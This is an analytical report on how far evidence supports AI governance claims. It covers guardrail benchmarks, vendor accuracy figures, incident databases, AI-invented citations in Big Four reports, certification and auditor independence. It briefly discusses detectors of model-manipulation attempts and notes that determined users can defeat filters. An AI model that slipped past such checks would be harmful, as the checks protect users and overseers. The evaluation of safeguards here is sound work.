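*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 filtering systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers sells guardrails. They tested input filters on 100 messages for each of 11 kinds of harm, including self-harm, fraud and hate speech, and on 300 harmless messages. The best filter, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, caught 94.9% of the harmful messages and flagged none of the harmless ones. It took 0.19 seconds per message, and running it on the bank's million messages would cost about $129, far less than paying people to review the flags.

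This is an excellent result on an easy version of the task, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content. The test also had too few harmless messages to measure a low false-positive rate. A filter that flags none of 300 harmless messages could still have a false-positive rate of about 1%, so the bank might get anywhere from zero to about 10,000 false alarms. The researchers ran the test five times, but on the same 300 messages, so the repeats barely narrow that range.

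A buyer who compared output filters only on recall could choose badly. When the researchers tested such filters, Ministral 3B, a small general-purpose model, had the highest recall, catching 96.1% of harmful replies, but it also flagged 6.9% of harmless ones. GPT-5.2 caught 95.4% and flagged no harmless replies, but it cost nearly 70 times as much and took more than twice as long.

False alarms were much more common among detectors that specialise in catching attempts to manipulate a model. The typical one flagged about half of the harmless requests that were worded like attacks. One commercial product, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. Ordinary customers rarely write like attackers, so the bank should see a lower rate of false alarms. Determined users can defeat filters, so recall on ordinary messages overstates the protection against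 those users.

The best specialised filters seem to have improved since 2025. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), general-purpose models given a very simple instruction outperformed specialised commercial products, and the researchers judged none of the five commercial systems good enough for high-stakes use. In its successor, *BELLS-O* (2026), the best specialised filters matched general-purpose models on plainly harmful content and were faster.

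*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of 19 guardrails. The researchers collected more than 150 policy documents from fields such as finance, law and education, extracted over 1,000 rules, and had language models write examples that broke each rule. The models then rewrote these examples to comply with the rule while keeping the same subject, and the rewritten versions became the harmless half of the test. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company whose products were not tested.

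In finance, IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 86% of the violations, AWS's Bedrock Guardrails caught 53%, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety caught none. Across all the fields, AWS's product caught between 27% and 80% of violations, and Microsoft's caught between 0% and 13%.

The low detection rates partly reflect a mismatch between the product and the test. Microsoft's filter monitors hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so it shouldn't be expected to detect insider trading. The mismatch explains less of its 11% to 13% detection rate on social media, where the rules cover hate speech as well as things like impersonation. A different severity setting might have helped. AWS released a stronger version of its filters in the month *Poly-Guard* appeared, so the researchers probably tested the older one. Even so, a bank that bought either product to enforce financial rules because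 of its general reputation would have had much less protection than it expected.

The false-positive rate also varied widely by subject. For Granite Guardian 3B, it was about 4% in finance but nearly 50% in social media messaging. These rates are calculated from F1 and recall, which is possible because half the test examples were harmless. The harmless examples were deliberately similar to the harmful ones, so real users would trigger fewer false alarms, but the finance result is still a poor guide for a messaging company.

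The scores for Meta's smallest filter, Llama Guard 3 1B, show how misleading F1 can be. The filter caught between 44% and 53% of violations in every field, and about half of its flags were wrong. A filter that flagged half of all messages at random would have scored about the same. Yet Llama Guard 3 1B had a higher average F1 than a version eight times its size, 0.485 against 0.423, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that smaller filters can compete. In cybersecurity, the larger version caught 70% of the violations, and nearly all of its flags were right.

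### New prompts and other languages

A filter may score well on a published test partly because its developers trained it on the same prompts, deliberately or by accident. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guardrails on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones, and accuracy was between 6.5 and 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts, depending on the model. The new prompts were also subtler, so the drop reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest drop, but apparently the same model later ranked first in the *BELLS-O* test of input filters, so a buyer's impression of it would depend heavily on which result they saw.

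*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. The detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 prompts it hadn't seen, so it caught none of the harmful ones. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation. Another possible reason is that the detector's makers built it to spot manipulative instructions, while the second test measures whether it can spot harmful requests. In that case, a company that bought it to block harmful requests would have the wrong tool, which is just as bad for the company's customers.

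Tests can also favour a filter in ways their designers didn't intend. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a filter from the Mistral family scored about 97% and beat every other system by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious because a modified Mistral model had written some of the test messages. After they had another model paraphrase those messages, the filter's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

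Guardrails can also be unfamiliar with a message's language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper by the makers of one filter, warns that a guardrail can score well in English and much worse in languages it wasn't trained on. *MrGuard* (2025) found that filters performed worse in such languages. The gap doesn't always appear, though. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), also a paper by a filter's maker, tested filters on 4,417 attack messages in English and the same messages in Russian. One competing filter caught 90% in English and 91% in Russian, while the maker's own filter caught 88% in English and 99.9% in Russian. The test contained only attacks, so a filter that flagged every message would have scored 100%.

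The labels in a test can be wrong too. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that an English benchmark labelled many harmless messages as harmful, so filters that correctly let them through were scored as missing harmful messages. The makers benefit from this claim because correcting the labels lowers their own filter's miss rate, but the point is reasonable. A bank that builds its own test should have at least two people label each message and settle their disagreements before it scores the filter.

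### What AWS and Microsoft publish

AWS's most prominent figure for its content filters is 88%, which it reports in three different ways. According to *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails image content filters provide industry-leading safeguards* (2025), the filters help customers block "up to 88% of harmful multimodal content", meaning text and images. A post on the AWS News Blog gives the figure as "up to 88% accuracy", and *Build responsible AI applications with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives it as "up to 88% more" harmful content blocked.

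Blocking 88% of harmful content, being 88% accurate, and blocking 88% more harmful content than another filter are three different claims. A filter that blocks 88% of harmful content misses 12%. A filter that is 88% accurate on a test where half the content is harmful might catch only 78% of the harmful content and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. If the comparison filter catches 40%, a filter that blocks 88% more catches about 75%. The launch announcement gives neither a test set nor a false-positive rate, and "up to 88%" describes the best result rather than the typical one.

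AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) is more informative. For the stronger version of the text filters, it reports recall above 78% and balanced accuracy above 88% across 14 languages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful content caught and the share of harmless content let through:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) ÷ 2

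These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 2%. In the bank's traffic, such a filter would catch 780 of the 1,000 harmful messages and wrongly flag about 20,000 harmless ones, so about 4% of the messages it flagged would be harmful. AWS attributes the figures to "our tests" but doesn't name the test set, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

AWS's 99% figure is for Automated Reasoning checks, which test an answer against written rules. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gives the example of a lender's mortgage assistant. The lender uploads its approval policy, and the software turns the policy into rules in formal logic, such as rules about down payments and credit scores. The software then translates each of the assistant's answers into the same logic and checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or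 could be true or false depending on unstated facts. The system can use that result to rewrite the answer.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) gives the figure as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This wording does not show what share of wrong answers the check catches, though a hurried buyer could easily read it that way. A check that approved everything would recognise all of the correct answers and catch none of the wrong ones. The logic is exact, but the translations into logic can fail. AWS acknowledges part of this in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), where it warns that the results depend on "how well a policy is defined". An executive at PwC, AWS's launch partner, called the product "a breakthrough in responsible AI" in the announcement, which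 is an endorsement rather than assurance.

AWS also reports that its grounding checks filter "over 75%" of hallucinated responses. This figure should be reported with a false-positive rate, because AWS warns in *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* that strict grounding can block too many valid answers when a chatbot summarises its sources instead of restating them.

Microsoft's *Transparency Note*, by contrast, offers "no universally applicable estimate of accuracy". It tells customers to measure both kinds of error on their own data, suggests starting with 50 examples per category, and recommends keeping human review. Fifty examples are enough to reveal a useless filter but too few to compare two good ones. If a filter catches 45 of 50 harmful messages, its true recall could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

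The table sets some of the independent results beside the vendors' figures. "Derived" means that the rate follows from the other published scores.

| Filter | Tested by | Content | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Waibl and colleagues | Clearly harmful or harmless requests | 94.9% | 0% of 300 messages |
| Ministral 3B | Waibl and colleagues | Model replies | 96.1% | 6.9% |
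| Granite Guardian 3B | Kang and colleagues | Finance rules | 86% | About 4%, derived |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Kang and colleagues | Finance rules | 53% | About 12%, derived |
| Bedrock Guardrails, stronger version | AWS | 14 languages, test set not named | Over 78% | About 2%, derived |
| Bedrock Guardrails, text and images | AWS | Test set not named | "Up to 88%" | None given |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Microsoft | Left to the customer | None given | None given |

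AWS's 78% and the independent 53% don't necessarily conflict, because the tests had different content and probably used different versions of the product. The gap is still a good reason for a buyer to run its own test.

### Comparisons in live use

None of these benchmarks or vendor documents reports a before-and-after or randomised comparison of complaints, errors or harm in live use. Waibl and colleagues note that their benchmark doesn't include real traffic. The benchmark results are therefore evidence of design. A company's own logs could add evidence of operation, but not of outcomes.

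False alarms are easier to find in logs than misses. The bank can read a few hundred flagged messages and see how many are harmless. But the 100 harmful messages that its filter missed are scattered among 989,110 unflagged ones, about one in 9,900. An employee who read 1,000 unflagged messages at random would have about a 10% chance of finding any. The bank would learn more by planting labelled test messages, as the insurer could do with its claims handlers.

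A randomised trial should be fairly easy to run, because software can assign each conversation to a group. A bank that doesn't want to leave anyone unprotected could compare two thresholds, or compare the older version of a product with the stronger one. AWS already suggests split tests for comparing its versions. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 conversations lead to a complaint about a harmful or wrong reply, and the bank hopes the stronger filter will reduce that to 4. The trial would need about 700,000 conversations in each group, which is a lot for one bank but not for a cloud company with many customers. It should also count customers who gave up after the filter blocked an innocent question, since they may never complain.

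### Harms that filters do not catch

Guardrails are the most measurable part of a trustworthy AI framework. A buyer can ask for a filter's recall and false-positive rate on the buyer's own messages before signing a contract and repeat the test after every update, but can't test a set of principles or a governance committee this way.

A content filter screens for harmful material such as hatred, violence or personal data, so it would not catch a bank's chatbot giving the wrong fee for closing a savings account. A grounding check might catch the error, but only if the document it uses is correct. If the bank raised the fee last week and nobody updated the document, the old fee will pass the check.

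Filters also don't assess whether a company should use AI for a task. If a lender has a language model decide who gets a mortgage, a filter can keep the model's letters polite and free of card numbers even if the model is bad at judging who can repay. An Automated Reasoning check can test whether a decision follows the lender's rules, but if the rules are unfair, unfair decisions that follow them will pass.

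Discrimination is particularly hard for these filters to detect, because it often appears only across many decisions. A lender's model might refuse 30% of the women and 20% of the men who apply with equally good finances, and every refusal letter could pass every filter. Finding the difference requires comparing decisions for similar applicants, which a filter that checks one letter at a time doesn't do.

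## What incident records and the sellers' own failures show

Unlike benchmarks, which test filters on prepared material, incident records describe harm to real people. If companies with governance programmes appeared in those records less often than similar companies without them, that would be some evidence that the programmes reduce harm. The AI Incident Database, from which PwC took the starting figure for its simulation, can't support that comparison.

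### How the AI Incident Database works

A record begins when someone submits a source, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. To check that the AI contributed meaningfully, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They then write a title and a short description, choose a date, and list the system, its developer, the organisation or person that used it, and the people it harmed.

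The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* concerns a KPMG report that GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scrutinized in its investigation series *Chasing the Hallucinations*. The entry's title includes the word "Allegedly" because editors record what sources claim and don't investigate the claims. Editors add later articles about the same event to the existing entry, so heavy press coverage doesn't inflate the incident count.

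The standard fields don't cover the controls a company had before the incident, though editors can log what it did afterwards, such as introducing new review rules or training. Anyone comparing companies with and without a framework would need another source to tell them which companies had one.

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, reports 233 incidents in 2024, up 56.4% from 2023. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports 362 for 2025, up another 55%. These totals change later because editors also add incidents to past years. For example, KPMG published its report in October 2025 and the errors became public only in June 2026, but the guide's dating rules place the incident in 2025.

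Incident counts can't be converted into rates, because nobody knows how many AI systems were in use or how often people used them. If use doubled between 2024 and 2025, a 55% rise in incidents would mean that the rate per use fell by 22%. If use grew by only 30%, the rate would have risen by about 20%. Comparisons between companies have the same problem, since a company with 500 AI systems and five incidents may well be more careful than one with ten systems and one incident.

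The count also depends on publicity. Stanford HAI warns that the database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a separate monitor that automatically gathers incidents from news in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Automation has its own weaknesses. The OECD labels as "AI generated" its summary for *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026), an entry about consultants who apparently trusted AI too much.

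One incident can involve a single person or thousands. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care as a result. Editors have to choose between recording one incident for the whole scandal and a separate one for each family, so the number of incidents depends on their choice even though the harm is the same.

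The biggest problem with using the database to judge controls is that it mostly leaves out their successes, though this is sensible for a collection of harms. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. This usually doesn't qualify as near harm, because a built-in safeguard contained the problem. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't qualify either if nobody relies on it. So if one of the insurer's claims handlers stopped a wrongful refusal before it went out, the event would probably never enter the database, whereas a refusal that got through might.

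Unlike incident counts alone, surveys can show what share of organisations report incidents. In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among organisations with incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%. These figures depend on what organisations notice and are willing to admit.

### A study of 480 incidents

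Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to find evidence about controls in the database anyway. From 1,365 records, they kept governance-related incidents from 2020 to 2026, then removed malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480. They used software to search the news reports and the database's own fields for signs that companies had met nine provisions of the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

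Journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders detected 456 of the incidents, or 95%. Companies' own monitoring detected only 24. The study compared the two groups' compliance with Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. It classed 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as fully or partly compliant, against 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

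The coding partly creates this gap, so the gap is weaker evidence for internal monitoring than it looks. The software coded whether a company had met the monitoring duty using keywords about monitoring and how the incident came to light, so detection by the company's own monitoring counted towards compliance. This is like finding that homes where a smoke alarm detected the fire are far more likely than other burnt homes to have a smoke alarm.

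Mumtaz and colleagues correctly report that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't address the overlap. The gap is much smaller for NIST's framework, at 95.8% against 58.1%. That score also covers steps such as withdrawing the system and informing the public, which have less to do with how the incident came to light. But it still includes monitoring, so some of this gap is probably built in too.

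The study also classes 77.1% of incidents as non-compliant with the monitoring duty because the news reports contained no evidence of monitoring. But a journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe the software company's monitoring arrangements. Many of the companies also couldn't have been breaking the AI Act at the time of the incident, because the EU adopted it only in June 2024.

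The researchers are more cautious about the GDPR and put 92.2% of the applicable incidents in a separate category for insufficient evidence. Yet they list data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data, as "99.6% absent". That percentage matches 478 of the 480 incidents, although the GDPR applied to only 219 of them. Companies often keep these assessments private, so their absence from news reports is weak evidence that they don't exist.

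The 95% figure also doesn't show how often companies detect their own failures. Suppose companies find and quietly fix 90 of every 100 errors, and journalists expose the other ten. Outsiders would then have detected every incident in the database, even though the companies had caught most of the errors themselves. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably misses many problems that companies resolve internally, and that companies with monitoring may be better run in other ways.

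Despite this, the paper uses the 24 internally detected incidents to project that compliance with the EU AI Act could rise from under 10% to over 85%. It warns readers not to treat the projection as a causal estimate, and the overlap in the coding is another reason not to.

In 57.5% of the incidents, the reports contained signs that someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system after the harm, usually in response to outside pressure. This is some evidence that many companies can switch a system off, though they do so late, once the problem is public.

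The AI Incident Database does not record when each company adopted its governance programme or how much AI it used, so researchers cannot use the database on its own to link these programmes to later incidents.

### False citations at the four largest accounting firms

Individual cases are more informative about specific controls. Between August 2025 and July 2026, outsiders found errors attributed to AI in reports by Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, all of which sell advice on governing AI. It isn't clear from outside which internal rules each firm applied to its report, so the table lists a relevant control that the firm recommends to clients.

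| Report | Found by | Relevant control in the firm's framework | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, for Australia's government | A university researcher | Manual review | Correction and partial refund |
| Deloitte, for a Canadian province | A local news outlet | Manual review | Corrections to citations |
| EY Canada, on loyalty schemes | GPTZero | Workforce training | Withdrawal and review |
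| KPMG, on AI agents | GPTZero | Checks that "validate and verify" outputs | Withdrawal and investigation |
| PwC Middle East, four reports | GPTZero | Company-wide training, testing protocols | Updates to some citations |

Australia's employment department paid Deloitte A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for an "independent assurance review" of a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney found that the report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. An opinion article by Germer (2026), *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, uses the US dollar figure in its title.

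Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that its team had used GPT-4o through a system licensed by the department. So the errors apparently did not come from an employee secretly pasting government data into a public chatbot. An approved tool can protect the client's data and still generate a reference that doesn't exist. Catching that requires a different control, such as having a person open each source.

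The Canadian report was a plan to deal with a shortage of nurses and doctors in Newfoundland and Labrador. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), a local news outlet found that it cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. The errors came to light in November 2025, a month after the Australian refund. But Deloitte had delivered the report by May, so the case doesn't show that the firm failed to learn from Australia.

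Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and that correcting them didn't affect the findings. Even if this is true, it isn't reassuring. Removing the studies should have changed something if the findings depended on them. Otherwise, the citations were there to make the report look better researched than it was.

EY Canada's report was about fraud in customer loyalty schemes. GPTZero checked every citation and judged that AI had invented most of them. The Australian Computer Society's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors* adds that references to Forbes, McKinsey and other well-known publishers had broken links or had never existed. EY Canada withdrew the report and said it was reviewing how it came to publish it. A spokesperson also cited the firm's "organisation-wide commitment to the responsible use of AI", which is evidence that a policy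 exists but not that it worked.

### What was wrong with the KPMG and PwC reports

KPMG's report described how companies around the world use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero checked its 45 citations and judged five accurate, 16 hallucinated, 12 doubtful and 12 too vague to trace. Many of the faulty citations paraphrase the title of a real web page, which is careless but would not necessarily mislead readers about the facts.

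The claims attached to the citations were a more serious problem. GPTZero compared 33 of them with their most likely sources and found that the sources fully supported 12, partly supported seven and didn't support 14. A case study about AI agents at KPN, a Dutch telecoms company, relied on an article in which the agents were people. Another, about AI agents at a Japanese railway, relied on a 2019 press release that didn't mention AI.

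GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but there is better evidence for some of them. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways, the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service told the Financial Times that they disputed what KPMG had written about their AI. KPMG removed the report, which had been public for eight months.

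PwC Middle East published its four reports between 2024 and 2026. According to International Accounting Bulletin's *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors*, they were meant to help partners win consulting work, and the Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings. The worst report promoted "Citizen Pulse", a PwC method for analysing public feedback with AI, and stated that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it. GPTZero found nothing in the cited sources to support this. PwC had run surveys under the same name in Australia, so the claim may be distorted rather than entirely invented.

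Another PwC report put the number of public charging points for electric cars in China at 13 million, while its source put it at 3.58 million. The larger figure matches the number of electric cars sold there since 2010. Such an error would be easy to miss because the source is real and covers the right subject. Only four citations across all four reports met GPTZero's definition of a fabricated one. PwC replied that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", as quoted in The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources*. That would fix the four fabricated citations, but not the claim about four governments.

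The evidence that AI caused the errors is stronger for Deloitte, which acknowledged using AI for both of its reports, than for PwC. In *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, Constantin (2026) calls a tag in a footnote's web address one of the giveaways. The tag shows that the link came from ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT wrote the report. GPTZero's software also gave an 84% chance that the "Citizen Pulse" report was entirely AI-generated, but a detector's probability is weak evidence on its own. The reports also contained ordinary human mistakes, such as a duplicated paragraph.

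AI use is still the most likely explanation for most of this, because people rarely invent a plausible article by accident. The Decoder asks whether this is an AI problem, since academics also cite sources loosely. The cause matters little to a reader who relied on a false claim, but it matters for judging the frameworks. If an employee wrote the wrong footnotes without AI, the firm's editing failed rather than its AI controls.

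### Cheating in KPMG's training tests

KPMG Australia has had 28 cases of staff using AI to cheat in internal tests. In one case, the firm fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to answer questions on a course about AI.

The firm's own checks found these cases, but not the false citations. So a control worked at least 28 times, and a firm that never looked would have had no cases to report. The number of cheats the checks didn't catch is missing, as is the number of tests that staff took.

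The cases also make test scores weaker evidence that training works. An AI developer could reach KPMG's 85% pass mark by having a chatbot answer the questions, and the score would then measure the chatbot's performance. A firm could estimate how much cheating raises scores by having a random sample of staff take the same test under supervision. If they averaged 70% and everyone else averaged 90%, cheating would probably explain much of the gap.

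### Whether the failures count against the frameworks

These cases refute any seller's claim that having a framework ensures that its controls operate. The firms wrote the frameworks, employ specialists in them, and have an interest in avoiding embarrassment, yet false citations got past whatever review took place before publication. Some stayed public for months, so nobody at the firms seems to have checked the reports effectively afterwards either.

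Each of these firms is a network of separate national or regional businesses. PwC Middle East published the faulty reports, while the articles about PwC's programme came from its US firm, and the two may have different internal rules. The faulty reports are therefore weaker evidence about the US firm's controls than they would be if PwC were a single company. But the firms in each network sell their services under a shared name, so clients can reasonably ask whether the controls apply everywhere.

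Deloitte's two reports were paid work for governments, so a seller couldn't explain those failures by saying that marketing papers get less scrutiny than client work. That could explain the EY, KPMG and PwC cases.

The cases don't show how often the controls fail. GPTZero's automated search found six faulty reports at EY, KPMG and PwC, but its articles on KPMG and PwC don't give the number of reports it searched, so the share that were faulty is unknown. *False info, real problems* (Gaetano, 2026) describes hallucinations as "untamed" at the largest accounting firms. That is fair if it means that the firms still publish some, but there is no basis for concluding that hallucinations are common.

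Large firms with quite good controls would probably still end up in the news, so the fact that all four firms had a case is also weaker evidence against them than it may seem. If each firm published 1,000 documents a year and three in every 1,000 contained invented citations, each would have a 95% chance of at least one faulty document in a year, and there would be an 81% chance that all four had one.

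There is also no comparison with firms that have no framework. Those firms might be much worse but escape notice, because journalists and GPTZero have more reason to examine a famous name. A fair comparison wouldn't be hard to make. Researchers could take 200 recent reports from consultancies with a published AI framework and 200 from similar consultancies without one, then check ten random citations in each report without knowing which group the report came from. Differences between the firms could still confound the result, but the study would give a failure rate for each group.

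The check missing in the KPMG case would also have been quick. At five minutes per citation, one person could have opened all 45 sources in under four hours. They would have had to read the sources as well as confirm that they existed. The article KPMG cited about UBS is real, so it would have passed a check for invented references, but it didn't support the claim about AI agents. A client could require this check in its contract and ask for a log showing who compared each claim with its source, and when. The log would be evidence that the check had been done on the client's own report.

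## What certificates, attestations and outside audits establish

Most buyers see a general document, such as a certificate on the seller's website or an accountant's report on the seller's controls, rather than a log of completed checks. These documents differ in who issues them, what criteria the issuer uses and how long a period the work covers.

| Document | Issuer | Criteria | Period | Highest level of evidence |
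|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The seller | The seller's own | Often none stated | Existence, if the seller is truthful |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The standard, with the controls the company selected | Three years, with yearly checks | Design, and operation in a sample |
| SOC 2 report, type 1 | An accounting firm | US accountants' criteria for security and related topics | A single date | Design |
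| SOC 2 report, type 2 | An accounting firm | The same | Usually 3 to 12 months | Operation |
| ISAE 3000 report | A practitioner, usually an accountant | Whatever the report names | The date or period in the report | Design or operation, depending on the subject |
| Test of one AI system | The seller, the buyer or an outside tester | The pass marks for that test | One version, on the test dates | Design, or operation if the sample comes from live use |

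None of these normally includes the comparison needed for evidence of outcomes.

A self-declaration is the weakest form of evidence, because a seller can describe its programme as "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" without anyone outside the company having looked at it.

SOC 2 reports are common among software companies. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which cover security (the only compulsory category), availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they operated over a period, and lists the tests and results. For example, a buyer might read that the accountant checked 40 departing employees and found two who could still log in a week after leaving.

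A SOC 2 type 2 report on security is good evidence that controls such as those on logins operated, but a chatbot company can have an excellent report while its chatbot gives customers wrong answers. Processing integrity, which covers whether a system's processing is complete and accurate, is closer to what the buyer wants to know, but the seller decides whether to include it.

An ISAE 3000 report can cover almost anything that has suitable criteria, so the buyer has to check which criteria the practitioner used and whether the conclusion gives reasonable or limited assurance.

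A system test is the only item in the table that has to involve the AI's actual outputs. The UK government cites, as an example, a service from BSI, the British standards body, that assesses a system's algorithms, models and datasets and uses an international standard to measure bias. The results can become outdated as soon as the developer changes the model, so a buyer needs to know which version was tested.

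### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls, grouped under nine objectives. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares it with NIST's framework and the EU AI Act, the standard governs how an organisation runs its AI rather than whether a particular system may go on the market. Contracts, laws or the organisation's circumstances have to determine what level of risk is unacceptable.

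Certification has two stages. In the first, the auditor looks mainly at the design of the management system, including policies and documents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* puts this stage at one or two days. In the second stage, the auditor interviews staff and observes the processes in use. The Irish standards body NSAI divides its audits in much the same way. Certification therefore provides some evidence that the processes operate, but the buyer usually sees only the certificate, without the list of tests and exceptions that a SOC 2 type 2 report contains.

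ISO (2025) published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that issue these certificates. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems, and at least 24 hours of relevant training. The audit team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious incidents to the responsible part of the management system. These requirements are sensible, though one year of AI experience isn't much for judging a complicated system.

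Companies could get certified to ISO 42001 for about 19 months before specific rules for its certifiers existed, according to Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026). Early certificates aren't necessarily bad, because general rules for certifying management systems already applied. But a buyer who is shown one should ask whether an accreditation body, which checks the certifiers, has approved the certifier for this standard. This can be hard to verify. Tesseract Academy reports that the relevant national register doesn't list the world's first such accreditation. In the UK, the accreditation body UKAS was still processing a second group of 12 applicants in 2025.

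### A certified retailer with a wrong chatbot

Suppose the clothing retailer whose chatbot promised 60 days for returns instead of 14 has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its policy requires the chatbot's owner to review 150 answers every quarter, record the errors and fix their causes. Management accepts an error rate of up to 2% for refund questions.

The auditor reads the policy, interviews the owner and inspects the records of two quarterly reviews. Each review found three wrong answers out of 150, or 2%, and the owner corrected them. The management system meets the standard, so the retailer gets its certificate. If customers ask 40,000 refund questions a year and the true error rate is also 2%, about 800 answers will be wrong.

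Nobody has lied or broken a rule here. The retailer chose how many errors its process would allow, and the auditor checked whether the process was reasonable and whether the retailer followed it. A stricter auditor might challenge the 2%, but the standard doesn't specify a better number.

The certificate could also be valid for simpler reasons. It might cover only the retailer's warehouse software. Or the auditor might have visited in March, and a manager might have changed the returns policy in June without telling the chatbot team, nine months before the next yearly check.

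One wrong answer is compatible with the certificate, but ignoring complaints about errors probably isn't. If customers complained for months and nobody investigated, the retailer would not be following its own process, and the auditor should record that as a failure to meet the standard.

Some marketing obscures this distinction. BSI, which sells certification, tells customers that ISO/IEC 42001 demonstrates that "decisions can be traced and explained". An auditor can confirm that a company keeps records of its AI's decisions and has a procedure for explaining them, but this doesn't establish that anyone can explain why a language model gave a particular answer. ISO's rules for certifiers require the certificate to state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services, so a retailer that advertised an "ISO-certified chatbot" would be misusing the certificate.

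The certificate must also identify the version of the company's statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has adopted and its reasons for leaving others out. A buyer should ask for that statement and check that the certificate's scope includes the chatbot. The buyer still has to test the chatbot with refund questions to find out whether it gives the right refund period.

### When the designer is also the assessor

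The value of any of these documents also depends on the issuer's independence. Suppose Deloitte designs the insurer's rule that a claims handler must approve each refusal, and a year later the insurer asks Deloitte to assess that rule. Finding that the rule was badly designed would embarrass colleagues and might lead the client to ask for its money back. This is the self-review threat. It can affect honest assessors too, because if the designers didn't realise that handlers needed to see the claim file, assessors who learned the same method may not notice either. A separate team would find it less embarrassing to report a flaw, but could still miss it if they were trained in the same method.

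Deloitte sells both AI assurance and the design of controls and guardrails. It says the assurance often involves independent model testing or an assessment of how a client has implemented and operates its risk framework. It also sells an "independent assessment" of AI risks that comes with advice on which controls to adopt. Deloitte doesn't say on the page whether one client can buy both the design and the assurance.

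The strictest rules apply to firms that audit a company's accounts. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of Enron, bars auditors of listed companies from selling those clients certain other services, including the design of financial information systems. The EU bans a similar list of services. The international ethics code for accountants prohibits audit firms from providing services to clients that are listed companies or other public interest entities if the work might create a self-review threat to the audit.

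These rules protect the accounts, so they cover AI only where it affects the accounts. A firm that audits a bank could not build the model that calculates the bank's loan losses, because it would then be auditing its own work. A refund chatbot has little effect on the accounts, so the same firm might be able to work on it. The bans don't apply to a firm that doesn't audit the company's accounts.

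Weaker independence rules cover other formal assurance work, such as an engagement under ISAE 3000. The firm must identify threats to its independence and reduce them to an acceptable level, or decline the work. Typical safeguards are to use different staff for the assessment and to have it reviewed by someone who was not involved in the design. The firm largely judges for itself whether these safeguards are enough. If it sells its "AI assurance" as ordinary consulting, even these rules may not apply, so a buyer should ask which professional standard governs the report.

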